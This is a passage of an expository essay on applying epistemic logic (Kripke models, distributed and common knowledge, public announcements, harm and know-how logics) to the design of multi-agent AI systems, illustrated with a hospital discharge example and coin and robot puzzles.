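# Using Epistemic Logic to Design Groups of AI Agents that Serve Human Welfare

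## What epistemic logic says about groups of agents

Epistemic logic is the formal study of who knows what, including what people or machines know about each other's knowledge. Philosophers developed it in the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1980s to reason about networks in which each machine has access only to its own part of the traffic, and logicians have since applied it to voting, bargaining and the division of property. Groups of AI agents are a natural next use. An agent in this literature is any system that receives information and acts on it, though in current practice it is usually a program driven by a language model.

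Suppose a hospital uses three such agents to arrange a patient's discharge. One reads the prescriptions, another reads the test results, and the third books the nurse who will visit at home. The patient is not in the conversation. The prescriptions include a drug, and the test results show a kidney problem that makes this drug dangerous. Each agent does its job correctly and none of them knows that the plan is dangerous, although together they have all the information they need to find out.

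Most work on making AI systems safe does not look at this kind of failure. Tennenholtz and Madmon argue in *Artificial Social Intelligence* that this work deals almost exclusively with one model and its human overseers, while agents that each work well alone can still produce bad results together. In an example they take from Gradwohl and colleagues, several lenders each use a classifier that passes a standard fairness test, but the loan market as a whole still treats groups of borrowers unequally. One cause is that the lenders' classifiers may be more closely correlated for one group than for another, so a person in that group whom one lender wrongly rejects is less likely to be approved by another. Better information would not fully solve this problem, because it comes partly from the lenders' incentives. But the problem in the hospital case is entirely one of information, and epistemic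 logic can describe it precisely.

### Worlds, and what an agent can rule out

A small example from *Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) can introduce nearly all the definitions. An opaque box contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny is up. Bob learns which side of the quarter is up. Charles learns only whether the two coins match. All three know which question each of them had answered, but not the answers the others received.

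The coins can lie in four ways: HH, HT, TH and TT, with the penny first. Each of these is a possible world, which means one complete way things might be, as far as the model distinguishes them. The model ignores everything else about the coins, and whoever builds it has to decide in advance which facts matter. For each agent it then records which worlds that agent cannot tell apart. If both coins show heads, Alice knows that the penny does, so she can rule out TH and TT but has to allow for both HH and HT. The full record looks like this:

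| Actual state | Alice (penny) allows for | Bob (quarter) allows for | Charles (match or not) allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | HH, HT | HH, TH | HH, TT |
| HT | HH, HT | HT, TT | HT, TH |
| TH | TH, TT | HH, TH | HT, TH |
| TT | TH, TT | HT, TT | HH, TT |

Logicians call such a structure a Kripke model, after Saul Kripke. It has three ingredients: a set of worlds, a relation $R_i$ for each agent $i$, and a list of the basic facts that hold in each world. To write $w R_a v$ is to say that when $w$ is the actual world, agent $a$ cannot rule out $v$. Knowledge then has a one-line definition:

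$K_a p$ is true at $w$ exactly when $p$ is true at every world $v$ such that $w R_a v$.

At HH, Alice knows that the penny shows heads because it does so in both worlds she allows for, HH and HT. She does not know that the quarter shows heads, because it shows tails in HT. The same test works for statements about knowledge. At HH, Bob allows for HH and TH. In HH Alice knows that the penny shows heads, and in TH she knows that it shows tails. Bob therefore knows that Alice knows which side the penny shows, though he does not know this himself. Knowledge about what agents know is called higher-order knowledge, and a large part of coordination depends on it.

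*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) applies the word "know" to processors in a network under only two conditions. What a processor knows must depend only on its own history (the information it started with plus what it has observed since), and it can know only what is true. Saying that a program knows something in this sense implies nothing about whether it has a mind. The definition is heavily idealised in one respect, since it assumes that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows.

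Belief is defined in the same way as knowledge, but with its own relation. $B_a p$ is true at $w$ when $p$ is true at every world compatible with what $a$ believes at $w$. Unlike with knowledge, these worlds need not include the actual one. If the penny shows tails but someone tells Alice it shows heads and she believes it, the worlds compatible with her beliefs are HH and HT, neither of which is the true state of the box.

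Logicians sort theories of knowledge and belief by the principles they accept, and three principles do most of the work. Truth says that whatever an agent knows is so ($K_a p \rightarrow p$). Positive introspection says that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it ($K_a p \rightarrow K_a K_a p$). Negative introspection says that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not ($\neg K_a p \rightarrow K_a \neg K_a p$). Each of them corresponds to a property of the relation. Truth holds when every world is among its own alternatives, and positive introspection holds when an alternative of an alternative is always an alternative too. The three systems that come up most often have unhelpful names for historical reasons:

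| System | Usual subject | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Truth, positive introspection and negative introspection |
| S4 | Knowledge | Truth and positive introspection only |
| KD45 | Belief | Beliefs may be false but never contradict each other; both kinds of introspection hold |

The coin box is an S5 model. In S5 the relation sorts the worlds into separate bundles, and an agent can tell which bundle it is in but not which world within the bundle. Much of computer science uses S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. The worrying assumption is negative introspection, which is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), because it requires an agent to have a complete overview of the possibilities and of its own information. Baltag and Smets also give an S4 version of the box in which the assumption fails. In one world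 an agent does not know that both coins show tails, yet it cannot rule out another world in which it would know this, so it does not know that it is ignorant. Such an agent has no reason to ask for help, which in the hospital would make this ignorance more dangerous than ignorance the agent knows about.

### Four things "the group knows" can mean

"The group knows that the drug is dangerous" could mean at least four things, which Halpern and Moses list. The weakest is distributed knowledge, $D_G p$, which means that the members of group $G$ would know $p$ if they put all their information together. The next weakest is that at least one member knows $p$. Mutual knowledge, $E_G p$, means that every member knows $p$. Common knowledge, $C_G p$, means that everyone knows $p$, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

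The model defines distributed knowledge by pooling the members' information. This rules out every world that any one member can rule out, leaving only the worlds that every member considers possible. The group's relation is therefore the intersection of its members' relations, $R^D_G = \bigcap_{i \in G} R_i$, and $D_G p$ is true at $w$ when $p$ is true at every world this relation reaches from $w$. At HH, for example, Alice considers HH and HT possible, and Bob considers HH and TH possible, so they have only HH in common. The same is true of Alice and Charles, and of Bob and Charles. The other three rows of the table work the same way, so in every world no single agent knows the state of the box, but any two of them together do.

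None of this requires anyone to have spoken. Distributed knowledge is potential knowledge, and a group can have it while every member remains ignorant for ever. That is the position of the hospital agents. Halpern and Moses give the general pattern: one member knows some fact, another knows that this fact implies $p$, and $p$ is distributed knowledge between them even though neither has drawn the conclusion. (The operator that gives Baltag and Smets's paper its title compares the distributed knowledge of two groups.)

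A group $G$ has mutual knowledge of $p$, written $E_G p$, when $K_i p$ is true for every $i$ in $G$. A group may need more than this, because everyone can know a statement without everyone knowing that everyone knows it. Suppose again that the state is HH, and consider the statement "at least one coin shows heads". Alice knows it because she knows about the penny, and Bob knows it because he knows about the quarter, so they have mutual knowledge of it. But Alice does not know that Bob knows it. As far as she can tell, the quarter might show tails, and then Bob could not rule out TT, where neither coin shows heads.

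Common knowledge leaves no such gaps, because it requires that everyone knows a statement, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An ordinary formula can't express this endless list, but we can define common knowledge in the model by following paths between worlds. Each path starts at the actual world, and each step leads to a world that some member of the group would consider possible at the current one. A statement is common knowledge when it is true at every world such a path can reach. Each further step corresponds to one more "everyone knows that". Formally, the relation is the transitive closure of the union of the members' relations, $R^C_G = (\bigcup_{i \in G} R_i)^*$, where the star adds a direct link wherever a chain of links already exists. At HH, Alice considers HT possible, and at HT, Bob considers TT possible. Such paths reach all four worlds, so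 Alice and Bob have common knowledge only of what holds in all four. They have common knowledge that Alice knows how the penny lies, but not of how it lies.

Pooling therefore uses the intersection of the relations and common knowledge uses their union, which is why pooled knowledge is much easier to have than common knowledge. Adding a member to the group can only shrink the set of worlds that pooled information leaves open and enlarge the set that common knowledge has to cover. A designer who adds a fourth agent to a team may well improve what the team could find out but also make it harder for the team to coordinate.

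How much the levels of group knowledge differ depends on how the agents are connected. Halpern and Moses point out that if all processors share one memory and know only what is in it, the levels are equivalent, so distributed knowledge is already common knowledge. If each processor has its own memory and they exchange messages over a network, all the levels are distinct, and for any two neighbouring levels there is some task for which the higher one is enough and the lower one is not. Both arrangements exist among language-model agents, some of which work from one shared record while others keep separate conversations and send each other messages. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same definitions to the connections between agents. It argues that the pattern of connections determines which kinds of group knowledge a system can reach, and that each round of feedback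 moves mutual knowledge closer to common knowledge, though more rounds require more communication.

### One public announcement

The simplest way for knowledge to change is through a public announcement, a message that everyone receives and sees the others receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) models an announcement by keeping only the worlds where the message is true and leaving the links between those worlds unchanged. The formula $[p!]q$ means that $q$ holds after a truthful public announcement of $p$.

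Let the state be HH, and let someone announce to all three agents that the penny shows heads. TH and TT disappear. This is what is left:

| Actual state | Alice allows for | Bob allows for | Charles allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | HH, HT | HH | HH |
| HT | HH, HT | HT | HT |

Bob could not tell HH from TH before the announcement, and TH has now been ruled out, so he knows the state of the box. Charles could not tell HH from TT, which has also been ruled out, so he knows it too. Alice already knew about the penny and has learned nothing about the coins. She is now the only one who doesn't know which side the quarter shows, even if her own announcement informed the others. She knows that Bob and Charles know the state, because they know it in both of the worlds she still considers possible. It is common knowledge among the three that the penny shows heads, since no path now leads to a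 world where it shows tails.

By a general theorem, any basic fact becomes common knowledge once somebody announces it publicly. Announcing a statement about knowledge, however, can make it false. If the announcement had been "the penny shows heads and Bob does not know it", it would have been true when spoken but false immediately afterwards, because Bob would have learned from it that the penny shows heads.

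A public announcement can also matter when everyone already knows its content. Halpern and Moses show this with an old puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. With two children, both muddy, the puzzle has the same structure as the example of Alice, Bob and the coins. Let the penny stand for Bob's forehead, which only Alice can see, the quarter for Alice's forehead, which only Bob can see, and heads for mud. The state is HH, so both children already know what their father tells them, but his statement still eliminates TT. The first time he asks his question, both say no. Alice's "no" eliminates TH, because in TH she would have seen that Bob's forehead was clean and concluded that hers was muddy. Bob's "no"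 eliminates HT for the same reason. Only HH remains, so the second time their father asks, both say yes. If he had not first said that at least one of them was muddy, their answers would have eliminated nothing, and they would have kept saying no however many times he asked.

Halpern and Moses add that it would not have helped for the father to tell each child privately. Similarly, when someone sends the same instruction to ten agents in ten separate conversations, each agent knows the instruction but has no grounds for relying on the others to know it.

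The rule assumes that messages are true and that everyone accepts them without question, but language-model agents sometimes make false statements. It also assumes that messages arrive. Halpern and Moses proved that a group cannot gain common knowledge through messages whose delivery is not guaranteed.

### From Hintikka to social software

The modern formal study of knowledge goes back to work that the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright published in 1951. In the 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, his compatriot Jaakko Hintikka gave it the possible-worlds interpretation that is still standard. Hintikka analysed what it means for one person to know something, and work on groups came later. David Lewis argued in 1969 that conventions rest on common knowledge. For example, drivers must know that red means stop and also count on each other to know it. Robert Aumann, working in game theory, gave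 the first formal definition of common knowledge in 1976.

The idea of designing with these notions came from computer science. Halpern and Moses, who first presented their paper in 1984, had noticed that engineers already talked about knowledge when they explained network protocols. An engineer might say that once the sender gets the acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. The official correctness proofs didn't mention knowledge, which made them hard to follow. Halpern and Moses proposed reasoning explicitly about knowledge and treating communication as a way of moving a group from a weaker state of knowledge to a stronger one. A designer can then ask which state of knowledge a task needs and whether the network can produce it.

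Rohit Parikh, a logician and computer scientist in New York, applied the idea to human institutions. In *Social software* (Parikh 2002), he proposed that people should construct and verify social procedures as systematically as computer scientists construct and verify programs. One of his examples is a method for sharing a cake among several people. One person cuts a piece for himself. Anyone who thinks it too large may trim it, return the trimmings to the cake and claim the smaller piece, until nobody objects. The last person to trim takes the piece, and the others start again with what is left. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Approaches to Social Procedures* explains, the proof that this method is fair resembles a proof that a loop in a program is correct. It shows that the statement "the rest of the cake is big enough for everyone still waiting" is true at the start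 and that trimming cannot make it false.

What people know matters even when two people divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose. If neither knows the other's tastes, it is better to choose, because the cutter can guarantee only half by their own valuation, while the chooser may get more. If their tastes are common knowledge, it is better to cut, because the cutter can make one piece slightly more attractive to the chooser and keep the piece that the cutter values far more. The rule is the same in both cases, so who benefits depends entirely on who knows what. Since this is about as simple as a social procedure gets, the example is a reason to be wary of judging a more complicated one without asking what its participants know.

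The analogy with software has limits. In *Topics in Social Software*, a thesis that Parikh supervised, Pacuit (2005) says that information exchange, including what people hide, and the incentives people need to do their part are important for social procedures but less crucial for programs. Groups of AI agents fall somewhere between the two cases, because they are software but also bargain, withhold information and act for owners whose interests differ.

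Social software never became a discipline with a settled method, and Parikh was content to call it an umbrella concept. In a reply printed in Van Eijck and Verbrugge's *Discourses on Social Software* (2009), he included social choice theory, game theory, the logic of obligation, judgment aggregation and fair division, and hoped that a common name would get people in these fields to notice each other. That has happened only in part. The encyclopedia article on social procedures still describes the field as scattered, with many contributors apparently unaware of relevant work in neighboring fields.

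The newest work concerns language-model agents. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) observes that engineers often build such systems as chains of messages. It cites an earlier complaint by La Malfa and colleagues that these systems borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent theory but leave out any explicit account of what the agents know. To address this, the paper proposes a guard. A language model may propose a call between two agents, but a separate component records who knows what, and the call goes through only if that record satisfies the condition for it. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) outlines a test of how close a group of language models can come to common knowledge, in which several agents have to coordinate over keys and doors by talking to each other. The paper offers a framework for experiments, and the evidence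 has yet to be gathered.

Using epistemic logic to design groups of AI agents that serve human welfare therefore draws on several strands of research, and no single school covers them all. Together, they suggest an order of work. The designer first states what counts as benefit and harm, then models what each agent knows, pools the agents' information, gives them enough shared knowledge to act together, and combines their judgments into one answer. The designer also has to decide how the group should act for people who disagree, allow for faulty and deceptive agents, assign duties in light of what each agent knew, and check the whole design before and during use.

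## Stating what counts as benefit and harm

Epistemic logic can show that the three hospital agents together had enough information to discover that the drug was dangerous. But a Kripke model does not rank its worlds as better or worse, so the designer has to specify the values, including that poisoning a patient is bad. A group that pools its information perfectly could still use it to hurt people more efficiently.

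Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, distinguish an implicit way of giving an AI system values from an explicit one. In the implicit way, the system learns patterns from data about what people do or approve of, and no part of it represents a value. In the explicit way, the designer states the values in a form that a program can process, such as logical formulas or a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, weigh a similar choice. If the system learns from behaviour, the designer doesn't have to specify ethical rules in advance, but the system may inherit the biases in its data. Stated principles are easier to inspect, but someone has to choose them, and there is no agreed list. A designer who uses logic needs the explicit way, because proving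 anything about benefit requires a formula that mentions it.

A useful definition of benefit has to specify particular outcomes, because people can appeal to the same value and still disagree about whether an outcome is good. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both appealing to the good of the community.

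### Benefit and harm as things a coalition can do

*Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* (Li and Lorini, 2026) makes this connection through preferences. In a concurrent game, all agents choose an action at the same time, and their actions together determine the next state. The game never ends, so each way it can play out is an infinite sequence of states, or a future. In every state, each agent ranks all the futures that could start there. A coalition's strategy specifies what its members do after any history, but it leaves a set of futures possible because the other agents may act in different ways.

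A strategy is strongly beneficial to a group if every future it leaves open is among the best for every member of that group. It is strongly harmful if every such future is among the worst for every member. The basic formula, with the letters changed to avoid a clash with the symbol for belief, is

$$\langle\langle C : P, Q \rangle\rangle\, \varphi$$

Li and Lorini formalize the claim that a coalition $C$ has a strategy that benefits everyone in $P$, harms everyone in $Q$ and guarantees $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ describes the next state or the whole future. If $P$ is empty and $\varphi$ is trivially true, the claim is just that $C$ can harm everyone in $Q$, and Li and Lorini call $C$ a danger to $Q$, written $\mathrm{Danger}(C,Q)$. If $Q$ is empty instead of $P$, $C$ is a potential benefactor of $P$.

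Their example has three robots. Robot 0 stands in a middle room, with a charging station in the room on either side. Robot 1 guards the right-hand door and robot 2 the left-hand door. Robot 0 wants to reach a charging station at some point, and the guards want it never to do so. There are eight combinations of actions, which reduce to four cases:

| Robot 0 tries to go | Robot 1 (right door) | Robot 2 (left door) | Robot 0 ends up in |
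|---|---|---|---|
| left | either action | blocks | middle room |
| left | either action | opens | left room |
| right | blocks | either action | middle room |
| right | opens | either action | right room |

If both guards always block, robot 0 stays in the middle room forever, which is its worst future and the guards' best. The guards together are therefore a danger to robot 0. But robot 1 alone is not a danger, because whatever it does, robot 2 could still open the left door and robot 0 could go through it. Robot 2 alone is not a danger either, for the same reason. A designer who tested the guards one at a time would therefore approve both.

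Li and Lorini give axioms from which one can derive every formula without "until" that holds in all such games. Whether this is possible for the full language is an open problem. Among the axioms are that a coalition does not lose a power by gaining members, that two coalitions with no member in common can combine their strategies and get both results, and that no strategy can both benefit and harm the same agent. The last two imply that if one coalition can guarantee a person's best future, no separate coalition can guarantee her worst, because together they could then do both at once. So to protect a patient from certain agents, it is enough that she and the remaining agents can secure her best outcome. Robot 1 is harmless by itself for the same reason, because robots 0 and 2 can get robot 0 to a charger without its help.

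A list of requirements is consistent if at least one possible system would satisfy all of it. In the worst case, the time needed to check this grows exponentially with the length of the list. If the requirements concern only the next step, the memory needed grows much more slowly, as a polynomial. The same bounds hold for the two older logics that Li and Lorini extend, which describe what coalitions can bring about but contain no preferences, so adding welfare does not raise these bounds.

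The definitions leave a lot out. A discharge plan that guarantees the patient a month of avoidable pain is not strongly harmful if another plan could have killed her. The definitions also leave no room for compromise, since no strategy can benefit both robot 0 and a guard. Weighing different people's interests requires a separate rule. Li and Lorini also define a weaker kind of harm, in which every future that a strategy leaves open is at most as good for the person as every future it excludes. Robot 1's blocking is weakly harmful to robot 0. But an agent whose choices make no difference excludes no futures, so everything it does counts as both weakly harmful and weakly beneficial to everyone.

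The proofs also assume that nobody is ever indifferent between all the futures still open to them. The robot example breaks this assumption, because once robot 0 has entered a charging room, it has achieved its goal whatever happens next. This does not affect the conclusions about the starting position. But the assumption fits poorly with a theory of welfare, because the gravest harms are irreversible. If a patient's ranking depends only on whether she survives, all futures after her death rank equally.

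### Worse than what?

Most hospital decisions are between middling outcomes, and the main rival definition, the comparative account, handles these better. Under this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) states this formally. An action that led to outcome $o$ harmed a person if some alternative would have led to an outcome $o'$ with $u(o) < u(o')$, where $u$ is the person's utility. The month of avoidable pain counts as harm under this definition.

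The account has two well-known problems. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone. The refugees are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the drone surely harmed them. Now suppose Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, though few people would say that Batman harmed him.

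Beckers and colleagues therefore make two changes. First, their test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed. The rebels did not kill anyone, and with that held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them. Second, they add a default utility $d$, and an outcome counts as harm only if it falls below $d$. Robin had no claim to the clubs, so his default is the utility of not having them. The default can vary with circumstances. A waiter who gets no tip may be harmed in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects one.

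Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), object that this definition is too permissive, because causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. They instead define harm by comparing what an agent did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues reply with the case of a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition.

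Both proposals leave the designer with something to decide, and much can depend on it. In one example, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and swerves into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely. If the model gives the car only those two options, swerving harmed Bob but spared him something worse, so Beckers and colleagues do not count it as "strict" harm. Bob insists that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If the model includes that third option, the harm becomes strict. The logic can't settle who is right, but it shows that the dispute is about which options belong in the model. Disputes about the default are similar. If a system that reads brain scans better than humans on average misses an operable tumour, the family will compare the result with what a human would have found, while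 the hospital will compare it with what its policy could have achieved.

Li and Lorini's definitions are good for setting outer limits on what a group of agents can do to people. A comparative definition is better for judging particular decisions, as long as the designer fixes the default and the list of alternatives before anything goes wrong.

### Possible danger and probable danger

Li and Lorini count a coalition as a danger if it is able to harm, however unlikely it is to do so. The usual alternative is to measure danger by the probability of harm. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, examines a related pair of views about risk. According to the modal view, a bad event is a risk if it happens in some possible world close to the actual one. In a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner is tortured, selling more tickets brings each player's probability of winning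 towards zero. The modal view explains why the players still seem to be at risk, since any ticket could easily be drawn.

The modal view of risk works less well for a builder who is about to drill into an old wall and wonders about the risk of asbestos. If the wall does contain asbestos, the bad event happens in the actual world, so on this view the risk is as high as it can be. The builder can't call the risk low without taking a position on whether the asbestos is there. Similarly, if a fair die lands on six, the modal view implies that rolling a six was a greater risk than rolling any of the other five numbers. Grossi accepts these consequences but thinks that both notions of risk are legitimate and that people easily confuse them.

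Li and Lorini's notion is cruder than either, because it ignores closeness as well as probability. This is an advantage when deciding on permissions, because the two guards can lock robot 0 out whether or not they ever want to, and a designer may prefer not to rely on their wishes. But the notion can't be used to rank dangers, and it doesn't cover an agent that could make a patient's death 99% likely without being able to guarantee it. One of the axioms also implies that all agents acting together, including the potential victim, can always bring about any one agent's worst future. A requirement therefore can't rule out all danger and has to specify which coalitions it covers. Li and Lorini plan to add a version based on probability and another that counts only harmful strategies that would be rational for the coalition to choose.

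### Having a cure and knowing which one it is

Being able to benefit someone is not enough either. Suppose a patient has one of three infections. Drug 1 cures infection 1, drug 2 cures infection 2, nothing cures infection 3, and the wrong drug kills. The patient in fact has infection 1. Whether the prescribing agent can help depends on what it can rule out:

| Infections the agent cannot rule out | It has a strategy that cures | It knows that it has one | It knows which one |
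|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | no | no |
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |

*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) develops a logic that distinguishes these three claims. Its example is a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, with nothing to show which is which. In its notation, $S_a p$ means that agent $a$ has a strategy that achieves $p$, and $H_a p$ means that $a$ knows how to achieve $p$. The agent in the middle row of the table satisfies $K_a S_a\, \mathit{cured}$ but not $H_a\, \mathit{cured}$. $K_a S_a p$ requires that some action works in each world the agent can't rule out, possibly a different one in each, while $H_a p$ requires a single action that works in all of them.

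A designer can close this gap by giving the agent more information, such as a test result that rules out infection 2. A drug that cured both infections would also close it, because the agent would then know how to cure the patient without knowing which infection she had. To know how to achieve a goal, an agent needs only enough information to choose an action that will achieve it.

Naumov and Tao define a coalition's know-how by distributed knowledge, so $H_C p$ is true when one joint choice achieves $p$ in every world that the members' pooled information leaves open. Two coalitions with the same power can therefore differ in know-how. In one of their examples, three agents decide between two options by majority vote, so any two of them control the result. One pair knows that one of the options will succeed but can't tell which. Another pair knows how to vote because one of its members can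 tell the two cases apart. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) gives a wartime version. A British convoy has three possible routes. A German submarine waits on one, and Russian mines block another. British codebreakers know where the submarine is, so the British know that a safe route exists, but they know which one it is only together with the Russians.

This pooling never has to happen, so a prescribing agent and a laboratory agent can "know how" to cure the patient even if the laboratory agent never sends its result.

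What an agent remembers also affects what she knows how to achieve. Suppose the traveller first chooses between two forks, knowing that the safe road is on the left at the first and on the right at the second. If she remembers which fork she chose, she knows how to reach prosperity. If she forgets on the way, she arrives knowing only that one of the roads is safe. Naumov and Tao assume that agents remember only what the current state records. This is reasonable for a language-model agent that starts each step with an empty conversation, and it means that a plan can fail at a handover even though every step was correct.

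A less plausible axiom extends negative introspection to know-how: a coalition that doesn't know how to achieve something always knows that it doesn't, at least if its members pool their information. An agent that satisfied this axiom would stop and ask when it didn't know how to proceed, though whether it has a duty to do so is a separate question. The axiom fits language models poorly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models often misjudged the limits of their own knowledge and were overconfident in their answers.

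### Preferences as facts that agents may not know

Agents may also not know what a person wants. Li and Lorini give each agent a separate ranking in each state, so an agent's preferences can differ between states. Their models do not include which states an agent can't tell apart, but a designer can add that information. Suppose the patient either wants to go home today despite some risk, or wants to stay until the risk has passed. The booking agent can arrange either. It knows that it has a strategy that gives her what she wants, but it doesn't know which strategy that is. This is the same situation as in the middle row of the table, except that the agent can resolve it by asking the patient rather than through a medical test.

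Designers often build one fixed utility function into every agent. In a possible-worlds model, this means the patient's ranking is the same in every world. The designer has then assumed, probably without noticing, that the patient's wants are common knowledge among the agents, so no agent in the model ever has a reason to ask what she wants.

Putting preferences into the worlds leaves open whose ranking should count. Beckers and colleagues point out that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, we may want to judge the harm by the parent's ranking rather than the child's. Preferences also change over time, but Li and Lorini require each agent's ranking of futures to stay the same. Tzeng and Dignum object to static preferences in general, partly because people make temporary compromises. For example, an employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation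 because a manager says to, and an assistant that inferred the employee's values from that negotiation would get them wrong.

### What people themselves come to know

A group of agents could give the patient the outcome she would have chosen but leave her with no idea what they did or why. If understanding is part of her welfare, the designer has to state that too. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that AI agents should serve people's epistemic goals, which concern knowledge, understanding and truth.

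These goals conflict even within one person. Someone may want a quick answer now and a good understanding of the subject later. An agent that offers to turn a user's notes into a finished essay serves only the first wish, and Marchal and colleagues suggest that it could instead ask what the user thinks of the structure. The conflicts are sharper for a whole society. Some people care most about protecting a shared body of well-supported facts, others about including forms of knowledge it leaves out. If a user wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat, a full and sympathetic account satisfies the user's curiosity but may also help spread the theory. Marchal and colleagues propose a fixed minimum, such as refusing to incite violence. Above that minimum, the agent would add context and leave the user in control. Because people will not agree on the goals, Marchal and colleagues want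 the systems to be at least transparent, accountable, open to revision and free of any single owner.

Notions of group knowledge help to state some of these benefits and harms. A shared body of facts is something everybody knows, perhaps even common knowledge. But Marchal and colleagues also warn that people's knowledge may become more uniform if most of them rely on agents trained on overlapping data. Mutual knowledge could then rise while distributed knowledge fell, because people would have less to tell each other. A designer who measured only what everyone knows would record this as an improvement.

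The loss of skill is harder to express. Marchal and colleagues worry that people who leave their thinking to AI agents will become worse at it. The standard definition of knowledge can't represent this, because it assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. Researchers have to measure the loss in actual people, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may take years to appear and that nobody yet knows how to quantify the epistemic health of a society.

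### Three requirements for the hospital

Let $A$ be the group of three hospital agents and $i$ the patient. The first requirement below uses Li and Lorini's logic, and the other two use Naumov and Tao's. A designer who wants all three needs models that specify both preferences and what each agent can't tell apart. Neither paper's proofs cover such models.

$$\neg \mathrm{Danger}(\{a\},\{i\}) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ in } A$$

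One requirement is that no single agent has a strategy that guarantees the patient's worst outcome. The robot guards would pass this test, so a careful designer would extend it to pairs of agents. The test covers ability but not knowledge, because agents can harm someone without knowing how to, as the hospital agents did.

$$H_A\, \mathit{good}_i$$

The agents together know how to reach an outcome that is good for patient $i$. The designer chooses a default, and $\mathit{good}_i$ is true in the states that the patient ranks above it. Her ranking is a fact about the world that the agents may not know, so they must either find out what she wants or have a plan that suits every ranking they can't rule out.

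$$\mathit{adopted} \rightarrow (K_i\, \mathit{adopted} \land H_i\, \mathit{stopped})$$

If the agents have adopted a plan, the patient knows that they have and knows how to stop it. With $S_i$ in place of $H_i$, a telephone number that cancels the plan would be enough, even if nobody had given her the number.

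## Modelling what each agent knows and believes

Two of the three hospital requirements refer to what somebody knows how to do, so testing them requires a model of which worlds each agent can rule out. A designer can write this model by hand, derive it from a description of how the system runs, or list the statements each agent holds and have a program work out the rest.

### Listing the worlds by hand

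The box with two coins needed four worlds. Each additional independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so $n$ facts give $2^n$ worlds. Ten facts about a patient give 1,024 worlds, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. The designer also has to write out each agent's relation between these worlds.

Uncertainty about what other agents know adds worlds to the model. In the coin example, everyone knew who had learned what. If Alice were unsure whether Bob had looked at the quarter, each of the four arrangements would need two versions, one in which he looked and one in which he didn't. If each of the three hospital agents may or may not have read each of ten documents, the model has to include 30 more yes-or-no facts. Together with ten facts about the patient, these produce $2^{40}$ worlds, or about a trillion.

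Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, notes that once a model exists, the time needed to check a formula grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the formula. But the model itself can be large, so writing one by hand makes sense for a small question, such as a dispute over a single handover, where people want to see every possibility on one page. The typical mistake is to leave out a world. If the designer never thinks of the world in which the laboratory swapped two samples, every agent in the model automatically knows that the samples were not swapped.

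### Deriving knowledge from how the system runs

The second kind of model, an interpreted system, starts from what the agents do. A run is one complete history of the system. At each moment of a run, every agent has a local state, which contains the information available to it, and everything else belongs to the state of the environment. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024), which applies such a model to vehicles at an intersection, writes $r_i(m)$ for agent $i$'s local state at time $m$ of run $r$. Knowledge then has this definition:

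$K_i p$ is true at time $m$ of run $r$ exactly when $p$ is true at every time $m'$ of every run $r'$ such that $r_i(m) = r'_i(m')$.

This is the earlier definition with moments in place of worlds. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* uses the same idea to turn any interpreted system into a Kripke model, which is always S5. The designer no longer has to specify the relations, but does have to supply the possible starting points, the rules the agents follow and what can happen to a message.

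Suppose the laboratory agent writes to the prescribing agent only when a result is abnormal, and its messages always arrive by noon. If the prescribing agent can read a clock and has received nothing by noon, it knows that the result is normal. But if the laboratory agent can crash, there is also a run in which the result is abnormal and no message arrives, so the prescribing agent doesn't know, even though its local state is the same. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that what an agent knows depends on which other runs are possible. Working out what agents know is harder if their instructions refer to knowledge, as in "discharge the patient if you know that the result is normal". The runs then depend on what the agents know, which depends on the runs, and finding a set of runs consistent with the instructions can be difficult even when there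 are only finitely many states.

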